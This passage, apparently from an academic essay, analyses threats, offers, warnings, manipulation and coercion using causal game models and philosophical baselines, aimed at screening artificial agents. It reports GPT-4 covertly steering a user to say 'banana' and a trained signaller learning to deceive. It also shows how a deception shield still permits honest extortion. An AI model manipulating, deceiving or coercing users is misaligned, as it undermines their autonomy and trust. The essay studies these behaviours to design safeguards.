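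*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Under one cited definition of *harm*, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off, on balance, without it.

Some of the four can be present without the others. Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to get a user to say the word "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, the model invited them to guess a long yellow fruit. When the user had already mentioned a banana, the model agreed it was a good choice, and when the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. By the behavioural test, the model intended the user to say the word. It did not tell the user about this intention, but the user came to no harm and did not need to believe anything false.

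Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use true statements. For example, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about real recent crashes. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully assents, and coercion if the person knows but does not assent.

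They follow the philosopher Allen Wood in defining coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. They also draw on work by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum to distinguish coercion from manipulation. Manipulation compromises the victim's capacity to decide, whereas coercion leaves that capacity intact and depends on it. A robber, for example, needs his victim to understand that handing over the wallet is the best option left, and to choose it.

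These two ways of identifying coercion sometimes give different results. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine that hides results to serve its own ends could exert coercive power over people who rely on it. Hiding results may leave users with only one acceptable choice, as Wood's definition requires. But users who don't know that results are hidden aren't aware of the influence, so it would count as manipulation under the awareness test. It also wouldn't be coercion in the working sense, because nobody has made a threat.

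Not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be covert. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. The idea that manipulation is covert influence belongs to the first group. An obvious objection is that people usually notice nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. In another of the entry's examples, a man makes it clear that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship unless a woman does what he wants. He openly proposes to make her worse off if she refuses, and people call this emotional blackmail and regard it as manipulative.

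On a pressure account, some honest threats are manipulation. The account places manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion, so a threat to sulk is manipulation and a threat with a gun is coercion. However, the scale does not distinguish Alice's threat from her warning, because Bob gains the same $9,000 by complying with either.

### The influence test on Alice and Bob

The *influence test* applies only the first condition for deception, that the sender intentionally causes the target's decision. We compare what Alice gets from speaking with what she would get from silence, the natural alternative, first with Bob responding as he normally would and then with his compliance guaranteed. Amounts are in dollars.

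| Case | Alice speaks and Bob complies | Alice stays silent | Alice stays silent and Bob complies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Offer | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Warning | 300 | 100 | 300 |

In every row, silence is worse for Alice than speaking, but it would be at least as good if Bob were guaranteed to comply. His compliance is therefore her reason for speaking in all three cases. Under the offer, she would prefer to receive the money without doing the job.

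In both the threat and the warning, Alice is indifferent between speaking and staying silent if Bob is certain to comply. She might therefore threaten him even if he were going to pay anyway, and an observer inferring her intention from her behaviour would wrongly conclude that she did not care about the payment. Any small cost of speaking removes this problem. If sending a message costs her a dollar, the threat is worth $999 and the warning $299, and she stays silent when his compliance is certain.

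Passing the influence test shows only that Alice speaks in order to influence Bob, not that she does anything wrong. The builder and the neighbour speak for that purpose as much as the extortionist does.

The other conditions for deception do not single out the threat either. The games have no chance variables, and Bob hears Alice's response rule or announcement before he decides, so he has nothing to be wrong about. His belief that she will press the button if he refuses is true, as is his belief that the field is going to burn.

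Alice doesn't need to conceal anything. Under both the threat and the offer, Bob knows what she wants him to do and how she means to get him to do it. Concealing the threat would defeat her purpose, because Bob can't respond to a threat he doesn't know about. A threat becomes more effective the better the target understands it, so proof that the button works would help Alice. Carroll and colleagues expect that making AI systems less covert would reduce unwanted manipulation, which is plausible if manipulation works by staying hidden, but Alice's threat doesn't work that way.

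An honest threat is therefore neither deception nor covert manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Alice's threat changes what happens to Bob if he keeps his money, but not the way he makes decisions.

The three conditions can occasionally misclassify an honest threat as deception. Suppose Bob's bank would refund his $10,000 if Alice destroyed it, but Bob doesn't know this and would refuse to pay if he did. By the behavioural test, he falsely believes that his money is unprotected. Alice has no belief about whether it is protected, because she would make the same threat in both cases. All three conditions hold, so by the definition she deceives Bob about his bank, even though she has never mentioned it.

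The problem is that the first condition requires her to cause his decision, but not his false belief. Sahbane and colleagues start from a definition by the philosopher James Mahon, in which the deceiver intentionally causes the false belief. Restoring that requirement would exclude this case, but would require applying the test for intention to beliefs, which are not variables in the graph.

### A threat Alice would not carry out

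With a bluff, Bob can be wrong about whether Alice is committed to her threat, because only she can see this. Suppose she is committed in one setting, which has probability 0.9, and uncommitted in the other. Bob does better by paying whenever the probability that she is committed is above 0.1, so her threat works.

Threatening Bob in both settings is worth $1,000 to Alice. The honest policy, threatening him only when she is committed, is worth $900 on average. If he were certain to pay in the uncommitted setting too, the honest policy would also be worth $1,000. So when Alice threatens Bob while uncommitted, she intentionally causes him to pay, relative to the honest policy.

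The other two conditions also hold when Alice is uncommitted. Bob falsely believes that she is committed, because he acts as he would if he had seen that she was, and he would refuse if he had seen that she wasn't. Alice does not believe that she is committed, because she threatens him in either case, so she deceives him. When she is committed, she can make the same threat without deceiving him.

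The calculation is very similar to the one for the war game, and in both games the deceiver's signal doesn't change the target's estimate of the odds. Alice threatens Bob whether or not she is committed, so he learns nothing about her commitment from the threat, and his estimate of its probability stays at 0.9. This bluff would not count as deception under a definition that requires making someone more confident of something false. It meets the three conditions because they compare Alice with an honest Alice, who would have kept quiet, and Bob would then have kept his money.

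However, the behavioural test for belief is too crude for threats that the target doubts. Suppose Alice is committed with probability 0.2. Refusing would cost Bob $2,000 on average, so he still pays. By the test, he believes that she is committed, even though he thinks there is an 80% chance that she isn't. A man who insures his house against fire would also count as believing that it will burn down, since he would buy the insurance if he knew it would and save his money if he knew it wouldn't. Bob has the odds right and pays as a precaution, so if Alice turns out to be uncommitted, it is hard to argue that he had a false belief about it.

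Because of this fault, a threat can count as deceptive even when the person making it is honest about the odds. Suppose Alice truthfully tells Bob that if he refuses to pay, a random device will press the button one time in five. The device has already drawn its result, but neither of them has seen it. Bob pays. Four times in five the device would not have pressed the button, and in those settings Alice counts as deceiving him, because she would have made the threat whatever the device had drawn.

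By contrast, a forecaster might warn of a one-in-five chance of flooding but would have kept quiet had she known that the river would stay within its banks. By the behavioural test, she believes the river will flood, so she does not deceive anyone. The conditions separate a threat from a warning here, but for the wrong reason, since Alice was as accurate about the odds as the forecaster.

### The case for leaving the definitions as they are

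Someone could accept all of this and still not want to change anything. They could argue that deception and coercion are different wrongs, so a definition of deception should exclude honest threats. Broadening it to include them would make it less useful for finding liars.

The conditions for deception refer to what agents do and would do, so a program can check them without any view of what is good for the target. But Carroll and colleagues argue that deciding which changes in a person are harmful requires value judgements, which will be politically contentious in realistic cases. They find such judgements even in technical proposals that compare a person's views with how those views would have developed without the system. The designer has to decide, for example, what counts as the absence of a recommender and what to do if people left to themselves would become more polarised. Any definition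 that separates Alice's threat from her offer by how well Bob does will need a similar comparison, which is another reason for caution.

The existing definition of deception may also help prevent more threats than it appears to, if we combine it with a rule against harmful acts. Suppose Alice is an artificial agent that reliably obeys a rule against destroying other people's money. Then she can't be committed to pressing the button. If Bob knows this, her threat won't influence him. If he doesn't, her threat is a bluff, which a rule against deception forbids. Together, the two rules would stop every effective threat to do something forbidden, without a separate rule about threats.

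They would not stop threats to do what the agent is otherwise free to do. The man who threatens to withdraw his friendship is free to withdraw it. A supplier may stop supplying a customer, and someone who knows an embarrassing truth may often publish it. If such people mean what they threaten, they don't deceive anyone. A rule that forbade all these acts to prevent the threats would also forbid a lot of ordinary behavior.

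### Training that removes influence

A designer who has only these definitions and wants to stop the remaining threats has to target the one condition those threats meet, intended influence. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) presents a method for doing this. It was designed for *delicate* parts of the world, meaning those for which a reward is hard to specify and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Nobody would want to specify which beliefs a recommender should produce, so the method is to train it to have no incentive to influence beliefs at all.

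A *path-specific objective* gives the system credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate variables. For each action $a$, the designer calculates the utility that would result if the delicate variables $Z$ took the values they would have had under some default action $\bar{a}$:

$$U_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}$$

The system then can't gain by changing $Z$. It may still change $Z$ as a side effect, because the objective doesn't reward it for keeping $Z$ as it was, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend the method only for things that deliberate influence can easily damage but accidental influence probably won't. They compare these to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

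If we treat Bob's decision as delicate and silence as the default, Alice gets credit only for what would happen if Bob did not comply, because he does not comply when she is silent. Threatening him is then worth −$500, compared with 0 for silence. Making the offer is worth 0 and giving the warning is worth $100, in each case the same as silence. She no longer has any reason to threaten him, but she has no reason to trade with him or warn him either. The threat is worse than silence only because pressing the button costs her money. If pressing it were free, she would be indifferent between threatening him and staying silent.

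Choosing the delicate variables more carefully would not solve this. The method has us choose which arrows in the graph may carry credit, and the threat, the offer and the warning all have the same graph. If we cut an arrow to remove Alice's incentive to influence Bob by a threat, we also cut it for the offer and the warning.

Sahbane and colleagues tried this method against deception, cutting the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's during training. It worked well in the war game. A signaller that can't affect whether the target attacks can earn only the 1 for suiting its type, so it learns the honest policy.

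In the second game, the signaller can earn only through the target's bet. The signaller sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, then sends a number to the target. The target bets on the original number, and the signaller earns something if the bet is right. One time in ten, though, the signaller can earn more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. Only the signaller can see when this is the case.

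The honest policy always reports the true number, and the deceptive policy reports the next one up whenever the signaller gains more by doing so. Under either policy, the target does best to follow the report, since it is right at least nine times in ten and a guess would be right one time in three. If the signaller gets 1 from a right bet and 2 from the wrong bet that benefits it, its average payoff is 1 under the honest policy and $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 1.1$ under the deceptive policy.

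The agent learned to deceive when there was no safeguard. With the arrow cut, it learned nothing, because its messages did not affect its reward and all policies were equally good. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. Such a system is meant to change what students know, so it would be useless if it had no incentive to do so.

Sahbane and colleagues propose *shielding* instead. A shield lets the agent influence the target but blocks any policy that fails a safety check. Training starts from a policy known to be safe. When the agent finds a better one, the program tests the three conditions for deception in every setting, using the current safe policy as the reference. If it finds no deception, the new policy becomes the reference. Otherwise, the program rejects it. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games,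 including the number game, where cutting the arrow had failed.

The experiments are very small, and Sahbane and colleagues describe them as a proof of concept. Each game has one time step, the target's policy is fixed, and anyone can work out the best policies by hand. Checking every setting might be impossible in a realistic problem, and the method needs a safe policy to start from.

Even a perfect version of the shield would not stop Alice from threatening Bob. Suppose we shield her in the bluffing game, starting from a policy of staying silent. The check rejects the policy of always threatening Bob, because she deceives him when she is uncommitted. It accepts the policy of threatening him only when she is committed, which is worth $900, so she can still extort him without bluffing.

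The shield also gives Alice a reason to make her threats real. Without it, she can get $1,000 by bluffing, so she doesn't need to commit. With the shield, she gets nothing until she is committed, so she would pay up to $1,000 for a device that bound her to press the button if Bob refused. Bob would then lose his $10,000 by refusing.

The shield blocks whatever the check identifies, so the fault lies in the check. A check for coercion would have to reject Alice's honest threat and accept her offer and her warning. Of the four notions behind manipulation, only harm differs among these three. Compared with Alice staying silent, Bob is $1,000 worse off if he gives in to the threat, $1,000 better off if he accepts the offer and $9,000 better off if he acts on the warning. Philosophers disagree about whether silence is the right baseline.

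## The view that a threat makes the target worse off than a baseline

Alice's silence seems a natural baseline for measuring Bob's gains and losses, because she leaves him alone if she says nothing. In other cases it is less clear what would have happened without the proposal, or whether that is the right baseline. Nozick's 1969 essay made this comparison central to the subject. Most later philosophers have either adjusted his baseline or tried to do without one.

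### Nozick's conditions

Nozick gives conditions for one person, P, to coerce another, Q, into not doing an action A. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, P aims to keep Q from doing A, and tells Q that P will respond to A with some consequence that would make A less attractive than not doing it. Q finds this credible and does not do A, at least partly to make the consequence less likely. The conditions also cover coercing someone into acting, since A can be a refusal. In Bob's case, A is keeping the $1,000.

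These conditions do not exclude offers. A travel agent who provides a holiday only to customers who pay also makes not paying less attractive than paying. A pharmaceutical company selling a life-saving drug could also say "your money or your life". Nozick therefore compares the consequences of Q's action under P's proposal with its consequences in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences worse than they would be in that course of events, and an offer if it makes them better.

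*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like this "coercee-focused" because they explain coercion by how the target's situation changes when the target receives the demand. Describing a change requires a starting point, so such accounts typically have a baseline.

P says what will follow from each choice, so we also have to decide which half of the proposal to compare with the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the half that the target likes less. A passer-by who keeps her valuables normally comes to no harm, but the robber proposes to harm her if she keeps them, so the proposal is a threat. A customer who keeps her money normally gets no holiday, and the travel agent's proposal doesn't change that, so it isn't a threat. Proposals that both reward compliance and punish refusal, which philosophers call "throffers", count as threats under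 this rule.

### The baseline test

To apply this in a causal game, we need an alternative policy for the sender, $\hat{\pi}_S$, and the policy that the target would follow in that case, $\hat{\pi}_T$. If $\pi_S$ is the sender's actual policy, the proposal passes the *baseline test* when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_S,\ \text{refuse}}[U_T] \;<\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}_S,\ \hat{\pi}_T}[U_T]$$

where $U_T$ is the target's utility. In words, refusing leaves the target worse off than it would be at the baseline.

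For Alice and Bob, the baseline is that she makes no proposal and he does nothing. Refusing the threat gives Bob −$10,000, compared with $0 at the baseline. The two payoffs are both $0 for the offer and both −$10,000 for the warning, so only the threat passes the test. The test captures a difference that the influence test does not, using only Bob's payoffs.

If Alice is bluffing and isn't committed to pressing the button, Bob actually loses nothing by refusing, so her bluff would fail the test. But Nozick's conditions concern what P *says* will happen, so we should calculate the left side from the response rule Alice announces, whether or not she would follow it.

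Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, separately compares what complying and refusing are each worth to the target with and without the proposal. A threat makes one of the two acts worse, while an offer makes one better, and neither changes the value of the other act. For Bob, the four values in dollars are as follows.

| Case | Complying, with the proposal | The same act without it | Refusing, with the proposal | The same act without it |
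|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | −1,000 | −1,000 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Offer | +1,000 | −1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Warning | −1,000 | −1,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |

The threat makes refusing $10,000 worse and the offer makes paying $2,000 better. The warning changes only what Bob knows.

Stevens developed his criteria to correct a simpler test by Steiner, which compares the outcomes of complying and refusing with a single baseline, what would have happened without the proposal. Steiner counts a proposal as an offer if complying is better than refusing and refusing is no different from the baseline. Alice's warning meets both conditions, so it would count as an offer. Stevens has a different objection, that Steiner assumes the target prefers to comply. Someone who proposes to trade a handful of beans for a cow is making an offer even if the owner would much rather keep the cow.

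Neither version of the test measures how much pressure the target is under. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, adds a threshold for this. Complying and escaping the consequence must be better than refusing and suffering it by at least some amount $n$:

$$u(\text{comply, no consequence}) - u(\text{refuse, consequence}) \;\ge\; n$$

The difference is $9,000 for Bob and presumably negative for someone told to hand over his money or have his shoelaces tied together. Zimmerman also imagines a man told to hand over $199 or have ink thrown on his $200 blazer. Zimmerman has no clear intuition about this case and doubts that anyone can set $n$ precisely.

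### The reference policy as a baseline

The reference policy in the definition of intention, which was silence in Alice's case, can also serve as the baseline for Bob's welfare. But the choice of reference policy now has moral consequences.

Adding policies to the reference set does little harm when we are looking for intentions, but a lot when we need a baseline. Alice could have done the job for free, which would have been worth $2,000 to Bob. If the set includes that policy and one unfavourable comparison is enough to make an offer a threat, then her offer is a threat, because refusing it leaves Bob $2,000 worse off than if she had worked for free. The test therefore requires someone to choose a single policy as the baseline.

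A baseline in which P stays silent also differs from one in which P does nothing. Stevens discusses a proposal by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt to use the situation in which P does not intervene as the baseline. Suppose a parent tells a child that there will be no pocket money if the misbehaviour continues. If the parent did nothing, the child would get no money, so by this standard the parent is offering a reward for good behaviour. Most people would call it a threat to withdraw a benefit. The baseline has to include the pocket money, because the parent would have paid it if the misbehaviour had never come up.

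Whether Alice's warning counts as a threat depends on the same choice. If we make the fire one of Alice's decisions too and choose "leave the field alone" as the reference policy, Bob's baseline payoff rises to 0 and the warning passes the test for a threat.

### The slave owner's proposal

Nozick saw that his phrase was ambiguous, because "normal" and "expected" can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. His best-known example is a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for no reason connected with the slave's behaviour. One day, the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now performs a task.

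Suppose that a beating gives the slave a payoff of −10 and the task gives him −4. The task is worth 5 to the owner, who doesn't care whether he beats the slave. If the slave refuses, he gets −10. On the *predicted baseline*, which is what we would expect from past experience, he would also get −10, so the proposal is an offer. On the *moralised baseline*, which is what morality requires, the owner would not beat him and he would get 0, so the proposal is a threat.

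The choice of reference policy doesn't affect the result of the influence test. The owner gets 5 from his proposal and 0 from either reference policy, whether that is beating the slave as usual or never beating him. If the slave were going to do the task anyway, the owner would also get 5 from either reference policy. So under both comparisons, the owner intentionally causes the slave to do the task.

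When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one that the target would prefer. The slave prefers the baseline in which he is not beaten. In a second example, a drug supplier usually sells an addict his dose for $20, but today the supplier will provide it only if the addict beats somebody up. Morality presumably requires the supplier to provide nothing, but the addict prefers the usual course of events, so the usual course is the baseline and the supplier is threatening him.

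In the causal game, this rule amounts to taking the higher of two numbers:

$$\text{baseline} = \max\{\,U_T(\text{predicted}),\ U_T(\text{moralised})\,\}$$

A proposal is then a threat if refusing it leaves the target worse off than either baseline would. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the target's preferences should matter only when the baselines differ. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if they always matter, an electricity company threatens its customers when it proposes to cut off those who don't pay, because the customers would prefer free electricity. This is the same problem as in the free job example, with the target's wishes selecting the generous policy. Gorr restricts which preferences count, but the encyclopedia's *Notes to Coercion* reports that he still accepts some odd results. If Jones severely disapproves of Smith's television watching and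 Smith proposes to stop for a fee, Gorr counts the proposal as coercive.

Stevens keeps the predicted baseline and accepts that the owner is making an offer. He notes that people welcome offers and shun threats, and that the slave would rather receive this proposal than not. He also argues that we don't consult morality when we identify threats in other cases. A blackmailer makes a threat when she proposes to reveal an affair, which we may suppose she ought to keep quiet about. She also makes a threat when she proposes to reveal an attempt to pervert the course of justice, which she ought to report. If the baseline were what she ought to do, only the first proposal would be a threat.

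Stevens doesn't think this excuses the slave owner, since he holds that some offers are coercive, which the working definition of coercion leaves open. His disagreement with Nozick is therefore partly about what to call the proposal. But the disagreement matters for a test meant to detect threats, because a test using the predicted baseline would not classify the owner's proposal as one.

Zimmerman has a deeper objection to the moralised baseline. He is responding to Nozick's later book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which argues that a worker who must take a job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else has acted within their rights. Critics of capitalism argue that it is unjust because such bargains are coercive. If we must decide what people's rights are before we can say whether a bargain is coercive, the critics can't use coercion as a reason to think capitalism unjust. Zimmerman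 asks "who would care" whether the bargain was coercive once the question of rights was settled.

He also thinks a moralised baseline explains the wrong thing. In his view, coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and the victim is unfree because he strongly wants not to be moved from one situation to another. An account with two baselines has to give one explanation for the slave, who suffers an earlier wrong, and another for the highwayman's victim, whose case we can understand without mentioning rights.

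But Zimmerman agrees that the slave owner's proposal seems coercive, so he needs a neutral baseline that makes it so. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his solution with the example of an employer who offers a destitute islander a job for very little pay. If the employer also stops people from building boats, Zimmerman compares the job with the islander's life if he could build one and leave. Similarly, nobody would beat the slave without the owner's interference, so refusing leaves him worse off than he would otherwise be. We can say this without knowing anyone's rights, but we must decide which of the owner's acts count as interference.

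The encyclopedia's reply is that any coercion on the island seems to lie in stopping the boats, not in offering the job. This is fair, but it is a weaker defense of the slave owner than of the employer, because the owner gets the task done by using the same beating that keeps the slave below the baseline.

### What the target is entitled to

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* develops the moralised view most fully, drawing on American legal cases about contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent. He sets two conditions for coercion. The sender must propose that, if the target refuses, it will make the target worse off than the target ought to be, which often means violating the target's rights. The target must also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

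The second condition is also moral. In Kiener's examples, a person may damage a car to save his arm but may not kill someone to save his flowers. Bob satisfies both conditions because he is entitled to keep his $10,000 and does nothing wrong by paying $1,000 to save it.

The case for using entitlements as the baseline is strongest where people in the same position receive the same proposal from senders with different duties. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, imagines someone who refuses to investigate the theft of your jewels unless you pay him $1,000. A private investigator may make this proposal, but a police detective may not, because the detective has a duty to investigate. In a town where the police never look into thefts, the predicted baseline would treat the two proposals alike, because you would expect no investigation from either man and refusing to pay would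 leave you no worse off than you expected. The entitlement baseline counts only the detective's proposal as a threat, however the police usually behave.

The size of the loss doesn't explain such differences. White also compares two supervisors who demand an employee's reports by the end of the day, one threatening to fire him if they are late and the other to slash his tyres. The employee would rather lose his tyres than his job, yet only the threat to his tyres seems wrong. Kiener compares two threats of the same act, "do your work or I will fire you" and "sleep with me or I will fire you". An employee who expects to keep his job is worse off after refusing either demand. On the moralised view, only the second threat is coercive, because he is entitled to keep his job if he refuses sex but not if he refuses to work.

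On the moralised view, a police officer who has every right to shoot a gunman doesn't coerce him by telling him to drop his weapon or be shot, because the gunman isn't entitled to stay unharmed while he keeps the gun. Kiener reports that opponents of the view consider this plainly wrong, and that it also fits badly with political philosophy, where people speak of state coercion whether or not the state is acting justly.

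Some threats also concern things that the sender is free to do. Zimmerman cites a donor who has supported a college for years and will stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and may be demanding something just, but he is still making a threat. White describes a man who threatens to destroy the only copy of his own book unless someone goes out with him. She has no right to the book's survival, but White thinks it would be wrong of him to make the threat. Both cases count as threats under a predicted baseline, since the donor would otherwise have kept giving and the author would have kept his manuscript.

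Wertheimer has some room to respond because, according to the *Notes to Coercion*, he accepts several baselines, and the choice among them depends on why we are asking. He uses a moralised baseline to decide whether coercion is wrongful or reduces the target's responsibility. A person screening an artificial agent's messages would want to catch wrongful threats, which favours a baseline of what the target is entitled to, but would first have to specify those entitlements for every target.

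London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, suggest a way to fix at least part of this. They want to distinguish AI systems that really assist people from those that coerce, deceive, exploit or dominate them. Their model follows the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which assesses a person's situation by what the person is able to do and be. A person $i$ has access to a set $\mathcal{X}_i$ of possible bundles of resources and a set $\mathcal{F}$ of ways of using them. Personal characteristics $\vec{c}_i$ and social conditions $\vec{s}_i$ affect the result. The person's freedom is the set of all the lives within reach:

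$$Q_i = \{\, f(\vec{x}_i;\ \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i) \;:\; \vec{x}_i \in \mathcal{X}_i,\ f \in \mathcal{F} \,\}$$

In these terms, Alice's threat removes something from Bob's set, namely keeping all his money. Her offer adds a finished job for $1,000 and removes nothing. Her warning also adds something, because London and Heidari count information as a resource and Bob can save his crop only if he knows about the fire.

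The slave case remains a problem if the baseline is his life as it is, because the owner's proposal adds a day without a beating. But the capability approach also holds that everyone has a moral claim to function above a threshold in each important part of life, and London and Heidari deny that a gain in one part can always make up for a loss in another. The owner keeps the slave far below any such threshold, whatever he usually does. If the baseline were set at that threshold, his proposal would count as a threat, and we wouldn't need a complete theory of rights to show it.

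However, a minimum alone would be too low a baseline to cover ordinary extortion. If Bob is rich enough, he can lose $10,000 and remain above every threshold, but Alice is still threatening him. Stevens makes the same point with a debtor who will repay a million dollars only in return for some favour. The debtor is threatening his creditor even if the creditor doesn't need the money. So we would have to add at least property and contracts to the list of entitlements. London and Heidari offer their model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They don't intend anyone to use it for automatic checks, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties.

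### The drowning swimmer

The other standard test case is a passer-by who will rescue a drowning swimmer only if the swimmer pays him. The swimmer drowns if he refuses, so whether the proposal counts as a threat depends entirely on what would have happened without it.

In a 2026 course handout on Nozick's essay, the predicted baseline makes the passer-by's proposal a threat if people there usually save drowning swimmers, and an offer if they usually let them drown. This is uncomfortable because the proposal becomes more innocent as his neighbours become more callous. The baseline also leaves open whose habits we should use, since he may never have saved anyone in a town where everybody else would.

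The moralised baseline avoids this only if we know what the passer-by owes the swimmer. The *Notes to Coercion* point out that throwing someone overboard violates that person's rights, but that it is less clear whether refusing an easy rescue does. If refusing doesn't, then on Wertheimer's account the passer-by can demand an exorbitant price without threatening anyone. His two descriptions of the baseline give different answers for someone who believes that the swimmer *ought* to be saved but has no *right* to be saved, and that person would have to choose which description to use.

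Neither baseline captures the fact that nobody would beat the slave if the slave owner were absent, whereas the swimmer would drown even if the passer-by were absent. Under Zimmerman's baseline, which removes the sender's interference, the slave's case is therefore coercive and the swimmer's is an offer. Zimmerman can still criticise the passer-by, since he grants that taking advantage of someone's bad situation may be exploitation even when it isn't coercion.

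The handout also prefers a neutral baseline, and proposes that we simply speak of "immoral offers". It objects to Nozick's drug supplier example because the supplier has only changed the terms of his offer. A shop that raises the price of bread well above inflation may be treating its customers unfairly, but it isn't threatening them. Zimmerman agrees about prices, at least when the customer can get a better one elsewhere. By Stevens's criteria, a monopolist who raises a price is making a throffer, though Stevens himself doubts this result.

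Defenders of a moralised baseline can reply that calling these proposals offers doesn't settle whether the swimmer has to keep an agreement to hand over everything he owns. Kiener reports that philosophers who define coercion without morality often admit that they can't directly say when coercion invalidates consent, and that they may need to add a judgement about whether the proposal was legitimate or the alternatives were bad enough. They still make the moral judgement, but at a later stage. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but an automatic check that used only the neutral definition would have no later stage and would accept the passer-by's proposal.

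### Defaults in definitions of harm

Researchers who define harm in causal models have the same difficulty, and their solutions can be carried over to threats. Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed a definition in 2022 that compares an action $a$ with a *default action* $\bar{a}$. In a given setting $\mathbf{e}$, the harm to a person with utility $U_T$ is the amount by which the action leaves that person worse off than the default would have:

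$$h_{\mathbf{e}}(a) = \max\{\,0,\ U_T(\bar{a}, \mathbf{e}) - U_T(a, \mathbf{e})\,\}$$

They compare settings one at a time because averages can hide harm. In one of their examples, half of all patients with a disease survive untreated. One drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are equal, but the second drug kills some patients who would have survived untreated, and they make up 10% of all patients.

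Coercion differs from harm here because a threat has to work through the target's decision. Suppose Alice says that if Bob refuses to pay, she will toss a fair coin and either double his $10,000 or destroy it. Under the definition of Richens and his colleagues, she harms him whenever the toss destroys his money. But Bob values money in proportion to its amount, so the proposal gives him no reason to pay. For a threat to someone with his preferences, the right comparison is between average outcomes.

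Using a default action as the baseline leads to the same dispute as using a predicted one. If the slave owner's default is to beat the slave, the beating counts as harmless, and if the passer-by's default is to walk on, letting the swimmer drown counts as harmless too. The formula works with any default, so it doesn't determine which one to use.

Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, also writing in 2022, instead use a *default utility*, a level of welfare below which a person counts as badly off. Put simply, an action harms someone if the person ends up below the default and the action, as opposed to some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. The default helps with a standard puzzle about harm, in which Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him, because a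 person without new golf clubs isn't below any sensible default.

A default utility is a natural way to represent an entitlement because it sets how well off the target should be without specifying what the sender would have done. It also solves the problem of the free job. If Bob refuses Alice's offer, he gets 0, which is not below a default of 0, so it doesn't matter that she could have been more generous. If he refuses her threat, he falls $10,000 below the default, and her choice to make the threat instead of staying silent caused that loss.

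The causal condition also helps distinguish the warning from a threat. Suppose Bob has a right that his neighbours not burn his crop. His entitlement is then 0, and he ends up at −$10,000 if he ignores the warning, so a baseline test that used only his entitlement would class the warning as a threat. But he would have lost the crop even if Alice had said nothing, so her announcement did not cause the loss. If the fire and the warning are treated as separate decisions, only the fire harms Bob.

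A default of 0 gives the verdict Nozick wanted in the slave case, because the owner could have chosen not to beat the slave. In the swimmer case, we still have to decide whether the default is being alive on the bank or being in the water where the passer-by found him. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern leave that choice to the modeler.

Separating the announcement from the harm also requires knowing that the harm would have followed anyway. This is easy to know in Alice's case, because she earns $300 by burning her field. It is harder in Nozick's example of an employer who tells his workers before a vote that he will close the factory if they choose a union. Whether his announcement leaves them worse off depends on what he would have done after the same vote if he had never hoped to influence it.

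## The view that a threat is defined by the threatener's reasons

Whether the employer is threatening his workers seems to depend on why he would close the factory. If a factory with a union would lose money, he has a reason to close it regardless of how the workers react to his announcement, and he is giving them information they would want before they vote. If the factory would still make money, and he would close it only to follow through on an announcement meant to influence the vote, he is threatening them. On this view, a threatened act is one that the sender would have no reason to carry out except for its effect on the target's choice. We need Alice's payoffs to apply this view, whereas the baseline test used Bob's.

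### An act the sender would rather not carry out

The idea is familiar from the study of bargaining and deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) says that someone who makes a threat claims he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred", and that the other party controls whether it occurs. His examples include a driver's threat to bump any car that doesn't give way and a threat to call a costly strike unless wages go up by a few cents.

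People also say "threaten" when someone merely points out that he would have a reason to do something unpleasant. For example, a landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police would want to call them anyway. Schelling suggests calling this a warning and keeping "threat" for cases like a landowner who says he will shoot. He thinks a country that says it will fight if attacked, or a firm that says it will cut its price if its competitor does, is only communicating its own incentives. If this deters the other side, both sides benefit.

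This distinction doesn't depend on which side would suffer more. The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa held that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling disagrees, because a driver's threat to smash his new car into an old one may succeed if the old car's owner believes it. So we don't have to compare Alice's $500 with Bob's $10,000, which would be difficult if they valued money differently.

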